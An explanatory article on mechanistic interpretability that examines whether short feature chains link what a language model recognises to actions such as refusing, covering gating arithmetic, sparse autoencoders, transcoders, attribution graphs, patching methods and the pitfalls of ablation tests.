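# Short circuits from meaning to action in transformer language models

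## What the claim says

Large language models are neural networks that continue a text one small piece at a time. A chat assistant is such a network after further training on conversations. It sometimes refuses a request, replies that it does not know an answer, agrees with the user, or picks one action over another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network's output by its internal parts, have looked for the computation behind these behaviours, and several of their results suggest that it can be short. In these cases, one internal signal becomes active because of what the text is about and switches on or off a later signal that drives the response.

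In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a chain of this sort in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic. They asked it how to make a bomb, and it declined. Its refusals very often begin with "I", so they worked backwards from that word. The word "bomb" activates a group of signals for bombs and weapons. Together with the word "make", this group activates signals for making a bomb, which activate signals for requests about dangerous weapons. Those signals, along with others that mark a conversation between a human and an assistant, activate a group for harmful requests and refusals, which raises the probability of "I".

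Two groups of signals lie between recognising the bomb and starting to refuse. Another trace in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the online series where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, has none. In that case the model had to assemble the word "bomb" from its letters. The researchers found no signals specific to making a bomb, and the bomb signals mostly fed the harmful-request and refusal signals directly. The method may have missed a step, so the second chain may be longer than it looks, but the two cases give a rough idea of how long these chains are.

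### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and holds a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token position. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from earlier token positions to the current one, and a feed-forward block, which many papers call an MLP and which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and runs the whole stack again. Each run is called a forward pass, so a refusal of fifty tokens takes fifty forward passes, and only the first determines the opening token.

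No layer replaces the vector that it receives. It adds something to it:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward block

This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and every layer reads from it and writes to it through linear maps. Layer 5's output is still part of the sum at layer 30 unless a layer in between has subtracted it. A later layer can therefore read an early layer's output directly, without involving the layers in between. Elhage and colleagues express this link between any two layers as a "virtual weight", the product of the early layer's output weights and the later layer's input weights. They also saw hints that some neurons and heads erase earlier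 content, so although the architecture allows direct reading, researchers have to confirm it case by case.

Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, by one estimate, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by a hundred to one. Many signals therefore have to share the same dimensions, and a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. For this reason, researchers describe the computation in terms of features. A feature is a direction in the model's activations, or a unit of a trained dictionary such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, that is active for a recognisable kind of input or effect. Its activation is a number that is zero when the feature is inactive and larger the more strongly it responds.

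### Semantic features, action features and gating

A semantic feature is best described by what in the text activates it, such as a dangerous substance or a familiar name. An action feature is best described by what it makes the model do, such as begin a refusal. To label a semantic feature, researchers collect passages in which it is active and look for what they have in common. They learn more about an action feature by turning it up or down and watching how the response changes. Many features fall in between, and in the bomb trace Lindsey and colleagues put features for harmful requests and refusals into one group.

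The distinction matters because recognition alone does not determine the response. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) describes four models whose answers to politically sensitive questions in Chinese ranged from propaganda and evasion to accurate information. In all four, a simple classifier applied to the internal activations could distinguish sensitive questions from harmless ones with 93.8 to 99.0 percent accuracy. The models had much the same information but responded differently, so the cause of the difference lies between recognition and response, or operates alongside recognition.

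Gating is the control of whether a later feature becomes active by an earlier one. The arithmetic is simple. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper that sets out the method behind the bomb trace, compute the contribution of one feature to another as the activation of the earlier feature times the weight of the connection. The later feature adds up all the contributions that reach it and becomes active only if the total passes a threshold. With the threshold written as a negative constant, the bias, the sum is

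total = activation × weight (for each earlier feature, added up) + bias

and the feature fires if the total is above zero.

In an invented example, one semantic feature connects to an action feature with a weight of 0.6 and a bias of −1.5. When the semantic feature has an activation of 4.0, the total is 4.0 × 0.6 − 1.5 = 0.9, and the action feature fires. At an activation of 2.0, the total is 2.0 × 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.3, and the action feature stays inactive. The threshold is an activation of 2.5. The connection acts as a gate because halving the input removes the output entirely instead of just reducing it. Similarly, a request that activates the semantic feature only weakly may leave the refusal feature completely inactive.

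A gate can also require two features at once. Suppose features for "make" and "bomb" each contribute 1.0 against the same bias of −1.5. Either one alone leaves the total at −0.5, but both together bring it to 0.5. A single gate cannot implement every rule, however. In an addition example from Ameisen and colleagues, a gate that fires for 1+4 and 2+3 must also fire for 1+3 or 2+4, because the same four contributions make up both pairs of sums. A feature for "the total is five" therefore needs an intermediate step. So does any behaviour that depends on how two things in the prompt match, when neither counts for or against the response by itself.

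Gating takes three forms. The examples so far are all excitation, in which the semantic feature pushes the action feature over its threshold.

In release from inhibition, a feature that suppresses a response is active by default, and recognition turns it off. Suppose a "cannot answer this" feature receives a steady 1.2 from features that respond to any conversation with an assistant. A feature for a familiar name, with an activation of 4.0 and a weight of −0.5, contributes −2.0, which brings the total to −0.8. The "cannot answer" feature turns off, and the model answers. Lindsey and colleagues found this arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku for questions about well-known people. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in a task where researchers insert a concept into a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects anything. Features that respond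 to the insertion suppress later features that promote the default answer "No".

The remaining form is redirected attention. An attention head scores each earlier position and converts the scores into shares that add up to one. If two positions score 2.0 and 1.0, the softmax formula gives them shares of 73 and 27 percent. If a feature lowers the higher score by 2.0, the shares swap, and the head copies mostly from the other position. The feature has changed what arrives downstream without sending anything there. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that when a multiple-choice question follows a statement of harmful intent, a "refuse and redirect" feature interferes with the heads that select an answer, and they often select a wrong option. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention shares fixed when they compute their links, so this form of gating does not appear in their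 graphs.

Papers differ on which part of the circuit they call a "gate". Frank uses the word for an upstream component whose state influences whether a later cascade begins. His main example is an attention head at layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The head triggers a refusal signal but contributes less than one percent of the direct push towards refusal at the output. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses the word for the downstream features, which promote "No" until something suppresses them.

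### What "shallow" means

A short circuit, or shallow circuit, is a causal chain with few feature-to-feature steps between the semantic feature and the action feature, however many layers it spans. The LessWrong post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* uses this sense when it contrasts "shallow single-hop" circuits with "deep multi-hop" ones. According to the post, a tracing tool can make a deep circuit look shallow.

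A path with few steps can span many layers. Because of the residual stream, a feature at layer 3 can act on a feature at layer 30 in a single step, whereas a chain of five steps can fit into six neighbouring layers. Lindsey and colleagues often saw links that skip layers. In extreme cases, a first-layer feature that responds to little more than a particular token had a marked influence on the output.

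"Shallow" has a different meaning in work on safety training. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, called safety training shallow if it mainly changes the first few tokens of the response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes this as a known property of current models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that models can recognize harm much later in a response: if researchers insert the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn, harmfulness remains easy to read from the model's internal state. These papers measure depth by position in the output, which doesn't determine how many steps the underlying computation takes. A model could use twenty steps to settle its refusal in the first three tokens, or a single step to check for harm at every token.

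"Few" has no fixed cut-off, and the number of steps counted depends partly on the tool. Ameisen and colleagues measured the average path length from prompt to output with two kinds of dictionary and got 2.3 and 3.7. Comparing two chains requires at least three facts about each: where it starts and ends as a fraction of the model's depth, how many intermediate steps researchers have identified, and how much of the generated behaviour changes when they alter the chain. Of these, the bomb trace shows the steps most clearly. It explains the first word of the refusal, and later passes produce the rest of the response.

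### Three versions of the claim

The weakest version of the claim is that, in some models and for some high-level behaviours, a semantic feature controls an action feature through few steps. To test a proposed link, researchers change only the semantic feature and check whether the action feature and the response change with it. The result counts against the link if the action feature does not change, or changes only through a long series of other features.

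*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a case of the last kind in a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Adding a direction for harm at layer 10 made refusal more likely at that point, but the effect faded within about two layers and was gone by the output. Refusal returned only when the researchers added the direction again at every generated token, and then with a recovery score of 0.65. The paper concludes that refusal in this model develops during generation and is not read out from a single pass. This is evidence against a short link within one pass, at least from this direction at this layer. It is weaker evidence about what happens when the model recognises harm by itself, because an added direction lacks the other features that normally accompany it, and a gate that needs both "make" and "bomb" would not respond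 to just one of them. The claim is that short links exist, so a result from one model cannot refute it. It would fail if the examples researchers have proposed repeatedly failed closer testing.

A stronger version of the claim is that such a link accounts for most of a given behaviour. If so, cutting the link should remove most of the behaviour on ordinary inputs, and switching it on at a natural strength should produce most of the behaviour. The claim is less plausible if the behaviour persists after the link is cut, if only extreme strengths have an effect, or if only the opening word of the response changes.

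Existing research gives reasons to expect trouble. Lindsey and colleagues call parallel mechanisms "the rule, not the exception", because almost every prompt they examined had several routes to the output, some cooperating and some competing. In their experiments on familiar and unfamiliar names, they had to intervene at strengths well above the natural ones, which they took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) separates two components of refusal in Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google. The first has a detectable effect from layer 9 onwards and the second only from layer 20. The second also shapes the wording of the refusal in late layers. Frank warns that a change in internal refusal signals need not alter the generated text, so an experiment has to measure both.

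However, a behavior that survives when researchers cut one route may still have been using that route. If two routes are each enough to produce a refusal, cutting either one alone changes nothing, even though both are active. Ameisen and colleagues make a related point when they call necessity a somewhat restrictive test for a mechanism. Researchers have to cut the routes separately and together before they can say how much each one contributes.

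The broadest version of the claim is that most high-level behaviours of language models work through short circuits from meaning to action. Evidence against it would be a sample of behaviours, chosen before anyone had traced them, that depended mostly on long or widely spread computations. Published circuits are a poor substitute for such a sample. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their case studies as existence proofs and a biased selection. Short circuits are probably easier to find and understand than long ones, so even if every published circuit were short, most behaviours could still depend on long computations that the method fails to resolve.

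Complexity alone does not refute the broad version of the claim. Lindsey and colleagues report that their most consistent finding is that even simple responses depend on an enormous number of interacting features, but they also note that a large share of these do basic work, such as detecting that a prompt is about numbers. A huge graph of features can still contain a short chain that determines the response. Identifying that chain is partly a matter of the researcher's judgement, unless an experiment shows that altering the chain changes the response and altering the rest of the graph does not.

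## How features are found and their links traced

To trace a chain like the one from "bomb" to a refusal, researchers break the model's activations into features, work out what each feature detects or causes, estimate how strongly the features act on one another for a given prompt, and intervene in the model to test those estimates. A mistake at any of these steps can make a circuit look shorter or more important than it is.

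### Breaking activations into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on activations from a language model. It takes an activation vector x, computes a long list of feature activations a, and tries to rebuild x from that list. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, write the two steps as

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

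The encoder matrix W_enc has one row per feature, and each row gives the direction to which that feature responds. The function σ turns weak responses into zeros. In its common form, JumpReLU, it leaves any value above a learned threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The decoder matrix W_dec has one column per feature, which is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. The standard training objective is

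loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

The first term grows with the reconstruction error. The second grows with the amount of activity, so training favours dictionaries in which only a few features are active at a time. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The dictionary needs many more features than the activation has dimensions. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used 64 times as many for Pythia-70M, a very small research model, and eight times as many for Gemma-2-2B. The reconstruction is still never perfect, and the remainder, x − x̂, is called the error term. The paper keeps this term in its circuits as a separate node so that no part of the computation is left out unnoticed.

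An SAE describes the activations at one point in the model, but not how a feed-forward block turns one set of features into the next. An SAE feature before the block affects a feature after it through many neurons, each with its own non-linear response. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that the usual estimate of this link multiplies the earlier feature's activation by the slope of the later feature with respect to it, and that this slope changes with the rest of the prompt. If a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one prompt, researchers cannot tell from that prompt alone whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the Polish feature would have any effect on other prompts.

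Transcoders remove this difficulty. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it is trained to predict a feed-forward block's output from the block's input.

TC(x) = W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

Since the transcoder stands in for the whole block, researchers no longer have to follow signals through its neurons. The contribution of one transcoder feature to a later one at the same token is

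activation of the earlier feature × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

The dot product is fixed and serves as the "weight" in the gating arithmetic, so only the activation depends on the prompt. If the decoder vector is (0.5, 1.0) and the encoder vector is (0.4, 0.4), the weight is 0.5 × 0.4 + 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.6. The same calculation with token embeddings in place of decoder vectors shows which tokens activate a feature directly. For one feature in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so Dunefsky and colleagues could identify it as a surname feature without looking at any text. Transcoder features seem about as easy to understand as SAE features. In a blind comparison of 50 of each, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

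A large weight between two features does not prove that the model uses the connection. Millions of features share one residual stream, and Ameisen and colleagues found strong weights between features that were never active together. They call these weights interference and filter them using statistics on which features occur together.

Their own dictionary is the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature reads from one layer and writes to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and y(ℓ) the output of the feed-forward block there, the CLT computes

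a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Each feature has one encoder vector and a separate decoder vector for every layer to which it writes. Training minimises the sum of two quantities:

reconstruction loss = Σ over layers ℓ of ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖²

sparsity penalty = λ × Σ over layers ℓ and features i of tanh(c × ‖W_dec(ℓ, i)‖ × a(ℓ, i))

Here W_dec(ℓ, i) joins all the decoder vectors of feature i into one long vector, and c is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty barely increases once a feature is strongly active. The penalty therefore limits the number of active features more than their strength.

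The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 percent. When the researchers replaced all the feed-forward blocks in a smaller 18-layer model with a CLT, the modified model predicted the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts. CLTs also tend to produce shorter paths than other dictionaries, which matters for any claim about short circuits.

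### What a feature detects and what it does

Researchers can study a feature by collecting the texts that activate it and by steering the model with it. They can also multiply its decoder vector by the model's output matrix to see which tokens the feature promotes directly (the "logit lens").

Arad and colleagues turned these checks into two scores and applied them to Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Both scores start from the 20 tokens that a feature promotes most according to the logit lens. The input score is the share of its most activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, the researchers amplify the feature while the model processes the neutral phrase "In my experience,". They take the highest-ranked token from the list, compute

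(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

and subtract the value without the intervention.

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. One layer-8 feature that responded to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. When the researchers amplified it heavily, the model repeated the word "school", as though continuing a text after "primary". A layer-22 feature had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair. Selecting features by output score raised the average number of on-topic tokens per generated text from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4.

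These scores work best for features close to individual words. A feature for dangerous chemicals that leads to a refusal only through a later feature could score low on both, because it responds to many different words and promotes none directly. Arad and colleagues found low values of both scores in the middle layers. To label such features, Ameisen and colleagues also look at which other features they connect to, but the labels can still be wrong. In their work on addition, they thought a feature represented sums ending in 5, when it represented only a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They expect the problem to be much worse for refusal features, which have many gradations and no exact list of inputs to check against.

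The same mismatch appears when researchers start from behaviour. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes a common way to build a steering vector, the difference of means, which subtracts the average activations on texts without a concept from the average on texts that contain it. Much of this work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that networks encode high-level concepts as directions or small subspaces. If steering vectors encode concepts in this way, a vector that steers towards a concept should contain the SAE feature for that concept.

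*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, 2026) tested this prediction on 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. The matching SAE feature was among the top 20 components of the steering vector in at most 0.4 percent of cases. None of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance, which is 0.125 percent for a random list of 20 from a dictionary of 16,000 features. Gradient-based training produced the vectors with the largest effects on behaviour, and these were nearly orthogonal to the concept features. Analytical methods seemed to do better, but most of their overlap was with features for formatting and syntax.

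The SAE may partly explain this failure. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that steering vectors fall outside the data on which SAEs train and contain negative components. An SAE cannot express negative components because its feature activations are never negative. The findings of Arad and colleagues suggest a second explanation. Researchers usually label SAE features by the texts that activate them but judge steering vectors by their effect on the output, and few features work well both for detecting patterns in text and for changing the output. If that is the reason, Shukla's result fits a model with separate semantic and action features, but it does not show that any circuit connects them.

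*Causality ≠ Invariance* reports a similar split among attention heads. The heads that drive performance on a task are largely different from those that represent its concept consistently across question formats, though both sit in similar layers. Representations can also change without much effect on behaviour. In an example from *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025), steering raised the share of active features related to "service" from 4.41 to 15.91 percent, while the text stayed much the same. A vector that makes a model refuse may therefore bypass its recognition of harm, so researchers have to identify the two ends of a circuit separately before they trace the link.

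### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph describes the computation behind one output token on one prompt. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. To make the links between nodes easy to compute, Ameisen and colleagues first run the original model on the prompt and record the attention patterns and the normalisation factors, which rescale the residual stream before each block. They then treat both as constants and add the error terms back in, so the simplified model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.

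With these quantities frozen, the only non-linear step left is each feature's own threshold. The total input to a feature is then the sum from the gating arithmetic, and each contribution to it, an earlier feature's activation times a weight, is an edge. The weight adds up every linear route from the earlier feature's decoder vectors to the later feature's encoder vector. Some routes run straight through the residual stream, and others pass through attention heads with their frozen patterns, so a single edge can carry information between tokens as well as across layers.

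In an invented example, feature S detects a dangerous substance, M marks a request for instructions about it, and R starts a refusal. S has an activation of 4.0 and influences R in two ways.

- On the direct path, the weight from S to R is 0.2, so the edge is 4.0 × 0.2 = 0.8.
- On the two-step path, the weight from S to M is 0.5, so M receives 4.0 × 0.5 = 2.0. With no other input and a threshold below 2.0, M has an activation of 2.0. Its weight to R is 0.6, so the second edge is 2.0 × 0.6 = 1.2.

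R receives 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.0 in total. The direct path supplies 40 percent of this (0.8 / 2.0), and the two-step path supplies 60 percent.

A real graph has far too many paths to list, so the researchers use a matrix. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the sum of all edges into the same node, so that the shares entering each node add up to one. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If N is the matrix of shares, N² contains all two-step paths, N³ all three-step paths, and the total influence of every node on every other is

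B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. In the example, the share from S to R is 0.4, from M to R 0.6 and from S to M 1.0. N therefore contributes 0.4 and N² contributes 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.6, the same result as before. If S had supplied only half of M's input, its two-step path would have counted for 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

Because the matrix uses absolute values, the shares measure the size of an influence but not its direction. If the edge from M to R were −1.2, the two-step path would still have a share of 60 percent, but it would work against the refusal.

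In the last step, pruning, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output, keep those that account for about 80 percent of that influence, and then thin out the remaining edges in a similar way. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The result can still contain hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group features with similar roles by hand. The groups in the bomb trace were made this way. The number of steps in a published diagram therefore depends partly on how the researchers grouped the features.

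The graph contains only active features, so it omits any feature that another has switched off. To find these features, researchers compare prompts that activate them with similar prompts that don't. Error terms also limit tracing, because they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model, in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing malware, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the refusal features back to their source.

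### Testing the graph in the original model

A path's share does not predict what will happen when researchers cut it. Suppose R in the example has a bias of −1.5. Its total is 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the model refuses. Without the direct edge, the total is −0.3, and without M it is −0.7, so either cut switches R off. With a bias of −0.5, R stays active after either cut, at 0.7 or 0.3. The shares are 40 and 60 percent with either bias. The graph also describes a simplified model, and the original may work differently, so researchers have to intervene in the original.

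Researchers ablate a component by removing its contribution, then observe what changes. They can set the contribution to zero, to its average over many texts, or to its value on another prompt. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) relays a warning that setting it to zero may push the model so far from its normal state that it breaks even when the component was unimportant. The risk is lower for SAE features, which are zero most of the time.

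Activation patching uses a pair of prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Researchers run the model on both, copy one activation from the second run into the first, and measure the change in the output, for example in the relative probability of "is" and "are". Marks and colleagues write this as

indirect effect = metric(first prompt, with the activation from the second) − metric(first prompt)

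The second prompt determines what the experiment tests. If the two prompts differ only in whether the request is harmful, the result suggests that recognizing harm produces the effect. If they also differ in length or topic, those differences may produce it.

Steering changes a feature directly, without a second prompt. Ameisen and colleagues use it to check their graphs. They reverse the sign of a group of features in a range of layers, hold the feed-forward outputs in that range at precomputed values, and record the effect on later features and on the output. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph shows one path from the name and another from the word "sport". Suppressing either group had a large effect on the answer "basketball" but a smaller effect on the other group, as expected for parallel paths.

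These experiments test short circuits less thoroughly than long ones. The attention patterns also stay frozen, so the effect of a feature on its direct neighbour follows almost automatically from the weights. The researchers call such direct links "nearly forced to be confirmed". The stronger test is whether the effects further along the chain also occur. Researchers can check several such effects in a long chain, but only the effect on the output in a chain with one link from a semantic feature to an action feature.

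Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the change in the second feature when the researchers ablated the first. This agreement weakens with distance. When the researchers disturbed the simplified and original models in the same way, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, and the differences grew with each further layer. An edge that spans half the model is therefore less certain than one between neighbouring layers, even though both count as one step.

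### Scoring thousands of links at once

Patching every connection separately is slow. GPT-2 small already has 32,491 edges between its attention heads, feed-forward blocks, input and output. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects together from two forward passes and one backward pass. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

(output of u on the corrupted prompt − output of u on the clean prompt) · (slope of the loss with respect to the input of v)

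The corrupted prompt is the altered one in the pair, such as "The key on the cabinet" in place of "The keys on the cabinet". The loss measures how far the model is from the behaviour under study.

The estimate fails where the response is flat. Suppose a response rises from 0 to 1 as an activation z rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger z. On the clean prompt z is 3, and on the corrupted prompt it is 0. Patching would lower the response from 1 to 0. But the slope at z = 3 is zero, so the EAP score is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0, even though the connection is decisive. A model that refuses with near certainty may be in such a flat region.

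Hanna and colleagues correct this with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the slope at several points between the corrupted and the clean input:

(output of u on the corrupted prompt − output of u on the clean prompt) · (1/m) × Σ of the slopes at m points along the way

In the example, five evenly spaced points put z at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. Only the first lies on the rising part, where the slope is 1, so the average slope is 0.2 and the score is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. With ten points the score is −0.9, close to the true change of −1. Hanna and colleagues use five points and blend the input embeddings of the two prompts. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also covers a version that blends the activations. That version is slower because it repeats the process for each layer.

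To compare the methods, Hanna and colleagues kept only the selected edges, gave all others their values from the corrupted prompt, and measured how much of the original performance remained, which is called faithfulness. EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on six simple tasks in GPT-2 small. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 edges. But on a task about who receives an object, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from full activation patching quickly passed 0.8.

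Two circuits can also share many components and still work differently. The circuits for naming an object's category and for matching a capital to its country had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. Shared components would therefore be weak evidence that two refusal circuits use the same mechanism.

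*Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that EAP and EAP-IG both need a corrupted prompt that aligns with the clean one. Changing one word is enough when studying grammar, but it is much harder to find a prompt that differs in only one respect when studying sycophancy or an agent's decision.

### Necessary and sufficient circuits

Marks and colleagues apply the same kind of estimate to SAE features instead of whole heads and blocks. They score every feature and error term, keep those above a threshold, and then score the edges between them to produce a sparse feature circuit. Unlike an attribution graph, this circuit usually covers a whole set of prompts, and each node is included because of its estimated effect on the output.

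A circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives when researchers ablate everything else. Marks and colleagues set all nodes outside the circuit to their average values and compute

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(C) is the score with only the circuit intact, m(M) the score of the full model and m(∅) the score with every node at its average. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full performance. The circuit as a whole is necessary if the behaviour disappears when researchers ablate the circuit and leave the rest alone. To measure this, they compute the same ratio for everything outside the circuit, and the ideal value is 0. They call this measure completeness.

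For subject-verb agreement, about 100 nodes in Pythia-70M and 500 in Gemma-2-2B accounted for most of the performance. When neurons were used instead of features, accounting for half of the performance took roughly 1,500 nodes in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. Ablating a few of the features eliminated the behaviour. But these faithfulness scores leave out the first third of the circuit, because early features respond to specific words and the test sentences used different ones. This gap is a problem for claims about a link from meaning to action, since the recognition of meaning may begin in that first third.

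One of these circuits gives an example of a short chain. In sentences that begin "The girls that the teacher sees", the model has to match the next verb to "girls", not "teacher". In the six-layer Pythia model, features for the number of the noun start at the input embeddings and act on features for the verb form in the last two layers. One pathway links the two groups directly, and another passes through features that mark the start and end of the inserted clause. Both pathways are part of the mechanism, but the circuit that the researchers labelled by hand, which had 86 nodes, had a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning that it accounts for only about a fifth of the model's preference for the right verb form.

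### What single ablations miss

Most of these tests assume that removing a cause changes its effect. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) discusses two ways this assumption fails, both familiar from philosophy.

The first is redundancy, as when either of two routes is enough to produce a refusal. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock is enough to break it, a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. Similarly, if two features in a network each push a later feature onto a plateau, a search that tests features individually will miss both.

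Some attention heads act as backups. They contribute little until researchers ablate another head, and then they take over its function. Ablating heads one at a time therefore identifies the main head but not its backup.

Testing every combination of components is impossible, so Mueller recommends both ablating a feature when it is active and injecting it when it is not. If the injected feature produces the behaviour, it is sufficient in that context, even if removing it elsewhere has no effect. It is unclear how often full redundancy occurs. Mueller wrote in 2024 that no one had yet demonstrated the simultaneous kind in large language models, though backup heads were already well documented. The effects of parallel causes usually add up, in which case each cause has a measurable effect of its own.

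The other problem Mueller raises is that dependence does not always carry through a chain of events. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would have lived without it.

The same can happen with S, M and R. Suppose the path through M still adds 1.2 to R, but S also inhibits R directly with an edge of −1.2, and other features and the bias contribute 0.5. If researchers ablate M, the total drops from 0.5 to −0.7 and the refusal disappears. Ablating S switches M off but also removes the direct inhibition, so R stays at 0.5. Both links, from S to M and from M to R, pass their tests, but S has no net effect on the refusal.

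If S affects M and M affects R, then S is guaranteed to affect R if M lies on every path from S to R and S can bring M to any value that M can take. Transformers rarely meet this condition because the residual stream offers many paths around any single feature. Mueller therefore advises researchers to treat each edge as a claim about only the two features it connects, unless they have shown that every path from S to R passes through M.

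The opposite policy, keeping only features that affect the output, has a drawback too, because it can make a circuit look shorter than it is. Marks and colleagues had found a circuit for continuing numbered lists in which a feature for "the next item" at layer 3 had no inputs. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the output, and found a chain that the original search had missed. It ran from features for single numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences.

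When changing the semantic feature alters the response, researchers can repeat the change while holding the action feature at its original value. If the response still changes, the semantic feature has another route to the output.

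## Why a tracing tool can make a circuit look shorter than it is

Lindsey and colleagues traced the bomb refusal with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features can write to the feed-forward outputs of many layers. This makes graphs easier to read, but it also lets the CLT leave out some of the model's steps. Suppose features A activate features B, which activate features C in a later layer. A CLT can learn features for A that write the outputs of both B and C. The graph then shows A → B and A → C instead of A → B → C. Every value is correct, but B looks like a side effect of A rather than the cause of C. If A detects a dangerous substance and C begins a refusal, the circuit between them looks shorter than it is.

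*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this error in a small network. The researchers set the weights by hand, so they knew the true circuit before they trained a dictionary on the network.

### A circuit with a known answer

The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1. XOR is true when its two inputs differ, so the whole expression is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. The network has two feed-forward layers and no attention heads. The first layer has four neurons:

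e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. If a is 1 and b is −1, e is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. In every other case e is 0. Either e or f is therefore active whenever a and b differ, and g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron, which adds up the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

| Inputs a, b, c, d | e, f, g, h | i |
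|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The expression is true for four of the 16 possible inputs. Each of the nine quantities from a to i has its own direction in the residual stream, so their signals don't overlap.

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed the output of both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. It had learned a lookup table that used only eight first-layer features, about two of which were active on a typical input. Four correspond to the four true inputs and write the intermediate values and the final output together. The other four each detect that one XOR is false and cancel whatever the first group wrongly adds.

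Such a table can work without an intermediate step. For the final output alone, four features are enough, and one of them could be

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

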